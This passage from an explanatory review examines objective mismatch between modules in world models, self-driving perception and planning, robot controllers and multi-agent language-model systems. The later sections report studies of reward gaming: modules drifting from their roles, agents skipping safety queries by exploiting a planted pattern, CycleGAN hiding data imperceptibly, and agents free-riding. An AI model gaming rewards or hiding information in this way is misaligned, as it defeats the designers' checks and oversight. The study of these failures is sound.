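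The Wall results are weaker evidence of a conflict than they appear. The bad plans exploited records in which the agent's stated position did not match the picture, and a model retrained on corrected records reached 82%, so better data would have largely solved the problem. In Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, the decline was much smaller, from 68% to 64%.

*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar error in single actions. The researchers took a recorded outcome as the goal and searched for the action that the model predicted would lead there. The model could score a slightly different action higher than the one that had produced the outcome, and taking that different action left the system further from the goal.

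A policy that trains inside a world model can also learn to depend on the model's mistakes. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies in a model that generates video of what would happen next. In one example, the video showed the robot grasping an object, but the same actions failed in reality. If training rewards the imagined grasp, the policy learns to repeat those actions. *WoVR* reduced the problem by starting many imagined attempts just before the difficult moment, so that errors had less time to build up. It also updated the world model with new recordings after the policy changed.

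Their method started with a policy trained on one demonstration per task and raised its average success on a set of simulated tasks from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier world-model method reached 50.9%, and training directly in the simulator with the same number of attempts reached 44.6%. On a real Franka robot arm, success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%. A world model can therefore be good for training a policy despite the model's errors, as long as engineers limit how far the policy can exploit them.

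More planning can also help. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let agents preview their options with video models. In a task where an agent moves around to identify a partly hidden object, increasing the average number of previews per attempt from 3 to 11 raised success from 53.4% to 61.0%. The small number of previews may explain the difference from Wall, where the planner evaluated 9,000 action sequences per problem. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a separate policy also proposed the plans, so the search was less likely to reach strange action sequences that looked good only inside the model.

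Researchers found that attractive video did not guarantee success, and that it mattered more whether the video followed the agent's intended actions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that the habit of scoring world models by image and video quality repeats the objective mismatch described in 2020.

### How should engineers score a car's perception?

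A self-driving car's perception module can be accurate about objects that matter little to driving. The usual score for detecting objects is average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found. This score counts a missed car in a distant car park the same as a missed car just ahead.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by its effect on a planner. They trained a network on recorded traffic to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measure how far apart the predictions are:

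$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \text{true objects}) \,\big\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

Here x is the car's position, Δ is the time ahead, and a perfect detector scores 0. Suppose the planner, given the true objects, assigns a 90% chance to stopping at a crossing and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses a pedestrian and those chances are reversed, the divergence is 1.76. If it misses a parked car behind and the chance of stopping drops to 88%, the divergence is 0.002. Philion and colleagues showed people scenes on which their metric and the standard ones disagreed, and the people sided with their metric 79% of the time.

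The method assumes that other road users don't react during those few seconds. It also evaluates every detector with one planner, which has its own weaknesses. If that planner ignores cyclists, failing to detect one doesn't affect the detector's score.

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested which detection scores predict how well a car drives. They ran 16 detectors in the same simulated car, keeping everything else the same, and sent each one along 36 routes through heavy traffic. For the planner-centred scores, they measured the distance between the path planned with the true objects and the path planned with the detected ones.

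| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Planner's average path error | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Planner's final path error | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The table shows the correlations without their signs. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The nuScenes score combines a version of average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. These errors tailor it somewhat to driving, but it involves no planner.

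Ordinary detection scores did well, and planner-centred scores did no better. But with only 16 detectors, a measured correlation of 0.805 could plausibly reflect a true correlation between about 0.5 and 0.93. The difference between 0.805 and 0.784 therefore means little, though the difference for collisions is larger. Schreier and colleagues also used only one planner and didn't test PKL itself, which compares whole probability distributions instead of single paths.

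The two studies also addressed different questions. Philion and colleagues examined which mistakes in a particular scene are worse, while Schreier and colleagues compared overall results for eight detector designs, each at two stages of training. A detector that has trained longer will usually find more objects of every kind, including those that matter for driving, so any sensible score will predict driving fairly well in such a comparison. The first extra round of training in PushT likewise improved both accuracy and planning. A high correlation among detectors of very different quality doesn't guarantee that raising a good detector's average precision further will make the car safer.

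Another reason for the disagreement is that a big change in the planned path isn't necessarily dangerous. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give examples with traffic cones. If the perception module reports a cone that isn't there, the car may make a long, harmless detour. If the module places a real cone slightly to one side, the car may swerve only a little and hit the cone. A metric based on changes in the path would rate the first error as worse. It also wouldn't penalize two imaginary cones that the car passes between without changing course, even though they made that path look riskier.

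Li and Yang measure how a perception error changes the planner's comparison between actions. In one example, a cone stands well to the left of the car's path, but the perception module places it in the way. The planner loses 10 points for hitting the cone and 5 for braking hard, so it brakes when it should drive on. Li and Yang split the error into a planning-critical part, which changes how the two actions compare, and a planning-invariant part, which doesn't. In this example, the critical part makes up only a third of the error. Their method needs a planner that gives each action an explicit value, so it doesn't directly apply to networks that only imitate human drivers.

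### Less detail, better driving

A perception module can also harm the planner by supplying too much detail. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues studied this in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) while developing a driving system called BevAD. Its perception module combines images from six cameras into a grid of features that represents the surroundings from above. The researchers first trained this module to detect objects. In the main comparison, they then froze it and trained a planner to imitate an expert driver.

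The planner normally receives one token, a small bundle of numbers, for each of the 100 × 100 cells in the grid. Holtz and colleagues removed the outer 20% of the grid on both the left and the right, which left 100 × 60 tokens, and then merged neighbouring cells. They tested each version on 220 short routes in a simulator:

| Tokens passed to the planner | Routes driven successfully | Trajectory error |
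|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 100 × 60 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 50 × 30 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 25 × 15 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 20 × 12 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

Compressing the grid from 10,000 tokens to 375 raised the success rate by 21 percentage points. Compressing it further, to 240 tokens, eliminated most of that gain, presumably because the planner lost details it needed.

Holtz and colleagues think the planner with the full grid learned to rely on coincidences, a problem known as causal confusion. For instance, it might memorise that the expert turned near a certain building instead of learning what made the turn correct. This planner often focused sharply on distant, hidden or irrelevant places. Hiding the sides of the grid only during the test also raised success to 41.4%, which supports the explanation because the planner did better without information it had learned to rely on.

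Object detection and planning also benefit from different levels of detail. A detector mainly needs a sharp view of the area around a car to locate it precisely. The planner searches the whole grid for anything that might matter, so a finer grid gives it more places to find a misleading pattern. Choosing the grid's resolution by detection quality alone could therefore make the driving worse.

The planner's own score would not have revealed the problem. Trajectory error, which measures how far the planned path is from the expert's on recorded drives, hardly changed between the worst and best of the first four versions in the table. An average over thousands of ordinary moments can hide a few catastrophic ones. The planner's training therefore had its own objective mismatch, since it rewarded imitation while the test measured successful driving.

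The experiment doesn't show whether the failure would still occur if the modules were perfect. With enough varied examples, a planner might learn to ignore the coincidences even when given the full grid. BevAD uses the full grid to train object detection and the compressed one to give the planner its overall view of the scene.

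## What do working cars and robots show about modular and end-to-end design?

BevAD's developers trained its perception module to detect objects, then froze it while the planner learned to drive. Other teams train all the parts together, or build a single network with no separate parts. These designs differ in what one part passes to the next and in which errors each part learns from.

In a fully modular car, engineers decide what information passes between modules. The perception module might send the planner a list of objects, with a type, position and speed for each. If a pedestrian is looking at her phone and the list has no field for that, the planner doesn't receive that information. Each module learns from its own score, so the perception module never learns from the planner's mistakes.

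Engineers can also keep the modules but train them jointly. The modules then pass on learned bundles of numbers, and the error on the final path flows back through all of them. The perception module usually keeps its own score as well, so training adjusts its weights θ to lower a combined loss, or measure of error:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{perception}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{planning}}(\theta)$$

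Suppose a change to the perception module would lower its own loss by 0.3 but raise the planning loss by 0.1. If the module is trained alone, training favors the change. Joint training adds the planning loss, multiplied by a weight λ, to the perception loss. With λ at 1, training still favors the change because the combined loss falls by 0.2. The increase in planning loss outweighs the perception gain only when λ is above 3. Joint training therefore accounts for the planning loss when it updates the perception module, but the two losses can still conflict.

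In the least modular design, one network turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands, with no separate score for recognising objects. People use "end-to-end" both for this design and for jointly trained modules, which causes much confusion. In their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that many influential end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate steps. These systems are end-to-end because training organises those steps around the final driving.

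### UniAD and its separate losses

The best-known example is UniAD, a driving system with four perception and prediction modules and a planner (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*). The first module tracks other road users, the second maps the lanes, the third forecasts how each road user will move, and the fourth predicts which patches of road will be occupied. The planner then chooses a path. The UniAD team called the method "modularized end-to-end training" in an interview with CVPR (2023), the conference that gave the paper a best paper award.

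Each module has its own loss. Hu and colleagues first trained the tracking and mapping modules for six passes through the data, then trained everything together for 20 more, because this order made training more stable. They also trained versions with some of the tasks missing and tested them on recorded drives. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit something:

| Tasks trained alongside planning | Average path error | Average collision rate |
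|---|---|---|
| None | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All four | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All four, as separate branches | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

In the last version, the tasks share the network's early layers, but the planner doesn't use their results. The extra tasks cut collisions by 44% when they fed the planner, but made collisions more common when they only competed with it for the shared layers. Whether separate losses helped or hurt therefore depended on how the modules were connected.

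The joint training did little harm to the perception modules. The lane-mapping score was 30.5% when the mapping module trained alone and 30.2% in the full system, while the tracking score rose slightly. UniAD mapped some features, such as pedestrian crossings, worse than specialised systems did. Hu and colleagues accepted this because they wanted perception to support planning, even if its own scores were somewhat lower.

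Some of the reduction in collisions may come from a hand-written procedure rather than from joint training. Before UniAD outputs its final path, this procedure moves the path away from places that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied. In a separate comparison, this step cut the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05% and slightly increased the path error.

The tests were also open-loop, which means that the plans did not control the car's movement. If a planned path drifts towards the kerb, the next moment of the recording still shows the car in the middle of the lane. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in a closed-loop test, where the car follows its plans.

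Later systems managed without most of UniAD's modules, although the 2023 results show that the extra tasks helped UniAD. The system in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) had a collision rate of 0.43% three seconds ahead, against 0.71% for UniAD, and ran 3.4 times as fast. *AutoE2E* (2026) keeps a camera view from above, navigation instructions, one extra task of reconstructing the route, and the planner. Its path error was about a fifth of UniAD's on one set of recordings, but only *AutoE2E* had trained on that kind of data, so the gap is weak evidence for comparing the two designs.

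### What the companies say

The companies that build self-driving cars disagree about how much structure to keep, though their systems have become more alike. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a hybrid. A fast network identifies objects by combining data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A slower vision-language model, which handles images and text, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the model can signal that the car should turn around even if the lane beside it is clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path.

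Errors flow back through all of these parts during training. The system also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which engineers can check. A separate validation layer examines each planned path before the car follows it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes an interview in which Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end."

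In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argued against both systems made of many small modules and pure end-to-end networks. Waymo had started with separate modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and noticing green lights, and found that this "modular spaghetti" became impossible to maintain. It also argued that nobody can properly understand the decisions of a network that turns pixels directly into steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet the company's safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

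Waymo's driver and the AI "Critic" that helps train it could share blind spots, a kind of weakness that matters for separately rewarded modules. The critic judges the driving, and Waymo says that without a good critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". But the driver, the critic and the simulator in which the driver practises all come from the same foundation model, as Waymo explained in December. The critic may therefore fail to penalise exactly the mistakes the driver is most likely to make. The validation layer is a second defence, because it applies fixed physical limits and traffic laws.

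Tesla abandoned explicit modules for a different reason. Understanding AI reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the modular approach had been much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". A network that imitates human drivers can learn trade-offs, such as how much discomfort to accept to avoid a short delay, without anyone setting weights for them. A hand-written reward for a single learner also needs such weights, so the difficulty isn't limited to modular systems.

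Wayve, a British company that raised $1 billion in 2024, trains a single network for the whole driving task and argues that this network adapts more easily to new cities. However, Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". The newsletter Understanding AI suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down the modules in their systems because investors like the idea of a radically new approach.

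Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has argued for combining modules. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) describes the choice between modules and a single network as a trade-off between two sources of error. Bias comes from a design too simple for reality, such as an object list that leaves out something the planner needs. Variance comes from fitting the training examples too closely and then failing on new ones. A single network has less bias but needs far more data to reduce its variance.

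Their best example is a rare farm vehicle. A car will quite often pass one parked beside the road but will seldom find one in its way. A network that learns only from driving decisions gets almost no feedback from the parked vehicles, since they don't affect the car's path, while a network with a separate score for recognising objects learns from every one. In this case, a local reward for recognising something irrelevant to the current decision prepares the system for a later one, when such a vehicle is blocking the road.

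Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also question whether more data can remove the last rare failures. Suppose 1,000 equally rare situations together cause a system to fail once every million hours. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day, the fleet has about one failure a day. To make the system ten times safer, engineers would have to fix 900 of the situations, which they estimate would take around three years. On their own assumptions it would take more than six, because each fix leaves fewer situations that can cause a failure, so the next one takes longer to appear. But modular systems face rare situations too, so the calculation is mainly a warning against relying on data alone.

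General Motors calls its design "compound AI". *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes shared layers that learn end-to-end, perception outputs that people can read, and guardrails that act directly on the planned path. GM intends to use this one system for products ranging from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, so it benefits from having parts that it can test and reuse.

GM's design also uses the perception module's outputs in training, to reward progress and penalise collisions. This could create a new incentive problem. If the collision penalty is calculated from the obstacles that the perception module reports, and is also used to train that module, the module could learn to lower the penalty by reporting fewer obstacles. Engineers can prevent this by calculating the penalty from independently checked positions, or by not using it to train the perception module. Agarwal doesn't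 report that the problem occurred.

Neither Waymo, Mobileye nor GM supports its argument with a comparison of two designs that use the same sensors, data and roads.

### Can safety records settle the question?

Waymo has the strongest published safety record. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to an analysis that Sataua reported in November (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). IIHS, an independent American insurance research institute, found 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people normally report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Axios (*Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026).

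These figures are good evidence that the whole service is safer than human driving where it operates. They can't isolate the effect of a hybrid architecture, because Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in almost every other way too. The cars have lidar and radar, and they never get drunk or tired. They also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Even a perfect comparison with humans wouldn't show whether a single network with the same sensors and maps would do better or worse.

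Failures are just as hard to attribute. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones, Sataua reported. A car can enter a closed lane because it missed the cones, relied on an outdated map or misinterpreted the cones. Investigators would need to know what each part of the system had output at the time before they could blame the architecture.

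### The Uber crash in Tempe

Investigators had that kind of record for one fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs how the system interpreted her:

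| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
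| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected her in plenty of time, but each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them, it couldn't work out that she was walking across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it. It assumed no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified her as one.

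When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

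In addition to the delay, Uber limited how suddenly the car could begin to brake. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if the car had braked as hard as this limit allowed, starting at the first sign of an emergency, the impact speed would have been between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

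The Volvo also had its own emergency braking module, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems could conflict. Their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car had no arbitrator to decide which command the brakes should follow if both systems sent one. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

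The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak supervision of operators. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

The technical failure was mainly in the interface design. A perfect classifier would have called Herzberg a pedestrian throughout, so the system would have kept her earlier positions and could have predicted that she would cross. The failure therefore doesn't pass the perfect-module test. The interface made an ordinary mistake far more dangerous, because when the classifier changed its label for her, the system discarded the positions that showed where she was going. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, observed that this left no room for a rule to avoid a moving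 object regardless of what it was.

Engineers set the trade-off between smooth driving and quick braking when they wrote the rules. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that one module had learned to raise its score at another's expense. Commercial pressure may have influenced the engineers. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) relayed press reports that Uber had made the system less sensitive to unidentified objects and was hurrying to offer paid rides by the end of the year. The report about sensitivity relied on anonymous sources.

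The crash supports arguments for both end-to-end and modular design. A jointly trained system might have learned to keep information about an object's movement when its label changed, because losing it would have led to bad paths. But investigators could find where in the chain of decisions the fault occurred because Uber's system used explicit labels and predictions. Uber then changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions, removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

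### Robots with a slow planner and a fast controller

Waymo needs a fast network alongside its vision-language model because the larger model is too slow for real-time control and estimates positions poorly. Developers of humanoid robots have the same problem. A large model can work out what "put away the groceries" involves, but it can't update its output quickly enough to stop an egg from slipping out of the robot's hand. Several developers therefore pair it with a smaller network that moves the joints.

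Figure, an American robot maker, described such a pair in *Helix* (2025). The slow model runs seven to nine times a second and sends the controller a list of numbers, while the controller issues commands 200 times a second. Both have the same training objective, which is to reproduce movements recorded while people operated the robots remotely. Training uses the controller's error to adjust the slow model too, so a message counts as good only if it helps the controller move correctly. This avoids the mismatch in the image-planning robot arms, where the planner had learned to propose scenes that its controller couldn't reach.

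At eight messages a second, the controller takes about 25 steps for each message, so it often acts on outdated information. Figure builds a matching delay into the training data so that the controller doesn't learn to rely on fresh messages, which it never receives in practice.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) also trains its slow and fast parts together, though some later robot models keep the controller's error signal from reaching the language model, to preserve what it has already learned. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) is more modular. One model plans the task and writes instructions in ordinary language, and another turns them into movement. DeepMind trained the two on different data to suit their roles. Engineers can read the instructions to see whether the plan or the movement was wrong. But a sentence carries less detail than the numbers that jointly trained parts can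 pass to each other, and the planning model may write an instruction the other model can't carry out.

Figure later moved back towards separate training for one part of the job. *Helix 02* (2026) adds a third network below the other two. This network runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. It learned in simulation to follow recorded human movements, so it has its own objective. Balance suits separate training because a robot can safely fall over millions of times in simulation, and because nearly every task needs it. But the network can still distort or fail to make a movement that the task requires if its training included nothing similar.

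## Does one shared reward remove the conflict?

Designers can train every module on the global reward instead of giving a module its own objective as Figure did with its balance network. A module then can't raise its own score while holding the system's score down, because the two are the same number.

*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to systems that search a collection of documents before answering a question. In their system, one module rewrites the question as simpler ones, a fixed search tool finds documents, a second module selects the useful ones and a third writes the answer. Engineers usually train such parts separately, for instance by scoring documents for relevance, but a relevant document doesn't always lead to a correct answer. Chen and colleagues instead gave all three trainable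 modules the same reward, which measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one. The system outperformed earlier methods on three sets of questions.

Each module still had its own small penalty, to make training faster and more stable. The rewriting module lost 0.5 points for producing more than four questions, the selecting module lost 1 for a duplicated or badly formatted choice, and the answering module lost 0.5 for a long answer. Without such penalties, a shared reward depends only on the result, so it is the same whether the last module found the answer in the documents or already knew it. One module can therefore take over another's job, or do almost nothing, without lowering the reward.

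### Two systems that stopped dividing the work

In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) studied role drift, in which a module departs from its assigned job during training while the system's final score stays the same or rises. They trained two language-model systems for ten passes through the data and rewarded only correct final answers.

One system answers yes-or-no questions using Wikipedia. A model writes a search query, a frozen search tool fetches passages, and another model, the Reader, answers from them. To test whether the Reader used the passages, the researchers changed them to support the opposite answer. For example, the original passages place Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo in California. If an altered passage places Mount Diablo in Nevada, a Reader that follows the evidence should no longer answer that the two mountains are in the same state.

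During training, the share of altered passages that the Reader followed fell from 86% to 54%. A Reader that ignored the passages would have scored about 51%. Meanwhile, the system's accuracy on the original questions rose. Cao and colleagues explain that the search tool sometimes fetches the wrong passage, so answering from memory is often safer.

In the other system, a Decomposer splits a hard question into simpler ones, and a much smaller model, the Solver, answers them in order. The Decomposer can read the supporting passages, but its instructions require a placeholder such as "#1" wherever a later question depends on an earlier answer. One question was which other county borders the county that contains Imperial, Texas. The Decomposer looked up the county in the passages and wrote "Pecos County" into the later questions, when it should have asked for the county first and then for the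 neighbours of "#1".

The share of sub-questions with planted answers rose from 14% to 60%. Most of the rise was sudden, with the share tripling in a single pass after the fourth. The Solver was too weak to answer many of the abstract questions, but it could copy an answer it was given. In the Texas example, the planted name answered only the first step, so the Solver still had to find the neighbouring county.

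Role drift passes the perfect-module test because a Decomposer that perfectly maximised the final score would plant answers whenever that helped the Solver. More training would therefore not remove the problem. But neither module gains at the other's expense, and the conflict is between the reward and the division of labour the designers wanted.

### How Role Anchor works

To limit drift, Cao and colleagues added a penalty called Role Anchor. It compares a module's predictions under two prompts, one that describes its role and a neutral one that leaves out some or all of that description. For each possible next token v, meaning a word or part of a word, the effect of the role prompt is

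$$u(v) = \log p(v \mid \text{role prompt}) - \log p(v \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The method calculates this effect for the module's five most likely tokens and subtracts their average, which gives ū. It then compares ū with its value in a frozen copy of the module from before reinforcement learning:

$$L_{\text{role}} = \text{average of } \big(\bar u_{\text{now}}(v) - \bar u_{\text{before}}(v)\big)^2$$

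Training maximises the final reward minus λ times this penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

Suppose the Decomposer is about to write either "#1" or "Nepal". Before training, the neutral prompt gives each a 50% chance, while the role prompt gives "#1" 80% and "Nepal" 20%. The two values of ū are 0.69 and −0.69. If training makes the chances 50% under both prompts, the role prompt no longer has an effect. Both values become 0, and the penalty is 0.69², or 0.48.

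However, the penalty only preserves the difference between the module's behaviour under the two prompts, so the behaviour itself can still change. Suppose training shifts the chances of "#1" and "Nepal" to 20% and 80% under the neutral prompt, and to 50% each under the role prompt. The values of ū are still 0.69 and −0.69, so the penalty is zero, even though the module now writes "Nepal" half the time instead of a fifth. Cao and colleagues allowed this deliberately so that a module could get better at its task, but engineers still need a separate test of whether the module does its job.

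In the experiments, those tests showed that the penalty worked. The table gives averages over three runs near the end of training:

| Measure | Final reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader system: correct answers | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader follows altered passages | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Reader correct despite an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| Decomposer system: correct answers | 55.0% | 29.7% |
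| Sub-questions with planted answers | 59.6% | 14.3% |

The Reader system scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because its instructions let it report that the passages don't settle the question. The penalty lowered this system's accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. With only 176 test questions, a single run has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true effect could be quite different.

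The penalty reduced the gain from training much more in the Decomposer system. Training raised accuracy by 31.0 points without the penalty and by only 5.7 with it. On average across the three runs, the penalty removed 86% of the gain, with a spread of 19 percentage points. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent learning came from the Decomposer doing the Solver's job.

That conclusion assumes that the penalty blocked only drift. If it also made useful learning harder, the 86% is too high. The researchers tried to rule this out by examining how the Decomposer's weights changed. Without the penalty, successive updates tended to point in a similar direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.36, where 1 means identical directions. With the penalty, the average was 0.07, close to what random directions would give. They infer that the system had little left to learn once the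 penalty closed the shortcut. But a penalty that disrupted all learning could produce the same pattern.

### Is drift a fault if the score rises?

Cao and colleagues argue that it is, because the designers wanted more than a correct answer on the test. A Reader needs documents when its memory is out of date or doesn't cover the question. The altered passages imitate a world that has changed, and on them the drifted Reader scored 59%, compared with 87% for the anchored one. The designers split questions so that several cheap Solvers could work in parallel and people could check each step, and both benefits are lost if the Decomposer does the Solvers' work itself.

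The argument is stronger for the Reader than for the Decomposer. An operator who updates a collection of documents needs the answers to change with it. But if the documents are often wrong and nobody updates them, some reliance on memory is sensible. In the Decomposer system, someone who only wants correct answers would choose the 55% score without the penalty over the 30% score with it. The low score may mean only that the Solver was too weak for the task. It had about half a billion parameters, compared with seven billion for the Decomposer, and the researchers chose such a weak Solver partly to increase the pressure to drift. With a better Solver, the Decomposer would gain less from planting answers.

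All the models were also small by current standards. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, found a similar shortcut in larger models when improving their instructions instead of retraining their weights. In his game, each of two agents chooses from several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by using a query and giving up the points for a task of its own. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their best safe option.

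An automatic method repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions to raise the overall score. With Muse Spark 1.1, a frontier model, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the use of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The rewritten instructions exploited a pattern that Malenfant had built into the game. The option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, so the agents could skip it and take the next best. With this shortcut the team could score up to 1.00, compared with 0.55 if both agents queried, so it was the better strategy as long as the pattern held.

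When Malenfant broke the link between value and danger, the team's success rate with the new instructions fell to 12.5%. When he made the lowest-valued option the unsafe one, it fell to zero. With the original instructions, the same model succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time under these changes. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, ended up with three sets of instructions that all scored 100% in the original game, so their scores couldn't be used to predict which would fail after the changes. The set that told the agents to query still scored 100% after both changes. The other two almost never led to queries and failed as Muse's had. Because Malenfant planted the pattern himself, the experiment doesn't show how often real tasks contain such a shortcut.

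### Photographs hidden in maps

A person can at least read the Decomposer's planted answers. In an older case, two image networks trained together passed information that people couldn't see. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, trains one network F to turn pictures of one kind into another, such as aerial photographs into maps, and a second network G to turn them back. Other networks check that the results look realistic. F and G also share a loss that measures how far the restored photograph is from the original photograph x:

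$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert$$

The designers hoped that this would make F draw an accurate map. But an ordinary map doesn't record details such as the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so it doesn't contain enough information to restore the photograph exactly.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that G restored such details anyway. In one case it reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the same area of the map looked solid grey. F had encoded the details in faint, rapid variations between pixels. Adding random noise to the map, typically about 3 brightness levels out of 256, was enough to ruin the restored photograph, and so was compressing the map as a JPEG.

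G helped F hide information by responding to fainter and fainter signals as training went on. This sensitivity also made the system easier to attack. Chu and colleagues could add an invisible signal to almost any map and make G produce a photograph of their choice. They warned that this kind of problem can arise whenever a loss depends on passing one network's output through another.

The hidden signal can also harm later modules. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) used CycleGAN to generate microscope images for training a network that outlines cell nuclei. Filtering out the hidden signal improved that network's results on two public datasets.

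### The partner that stopped contributing

People who share a reward may also free-ride, leaving the work to others. Malenfant recounts that the economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982. Suppose an effort costs a worker 6 and earns the team 10. If two workers split the earnings equally, the one who makes the effort gains only 5, so neither has a reason to make it. A shared reward for modules seems to avoid this, because each module receives the full 10 and usually loses nothing by making the effort. But the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding among the recurring failures of language models trained together.

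Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined this question in ReMA, a system for solving mathematics problems. A planning agent breaks down the problem and monitors progress, while a reasoning agent does the calculations. They take turns, and every turn receives the same credit based on the final answer.

In one example, the problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planning agent did the whole calculation itself, overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent replied with a blank message and then repeated 2,520 as the final answer.

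The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent's grew. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies reduced the gap but didn't close it.

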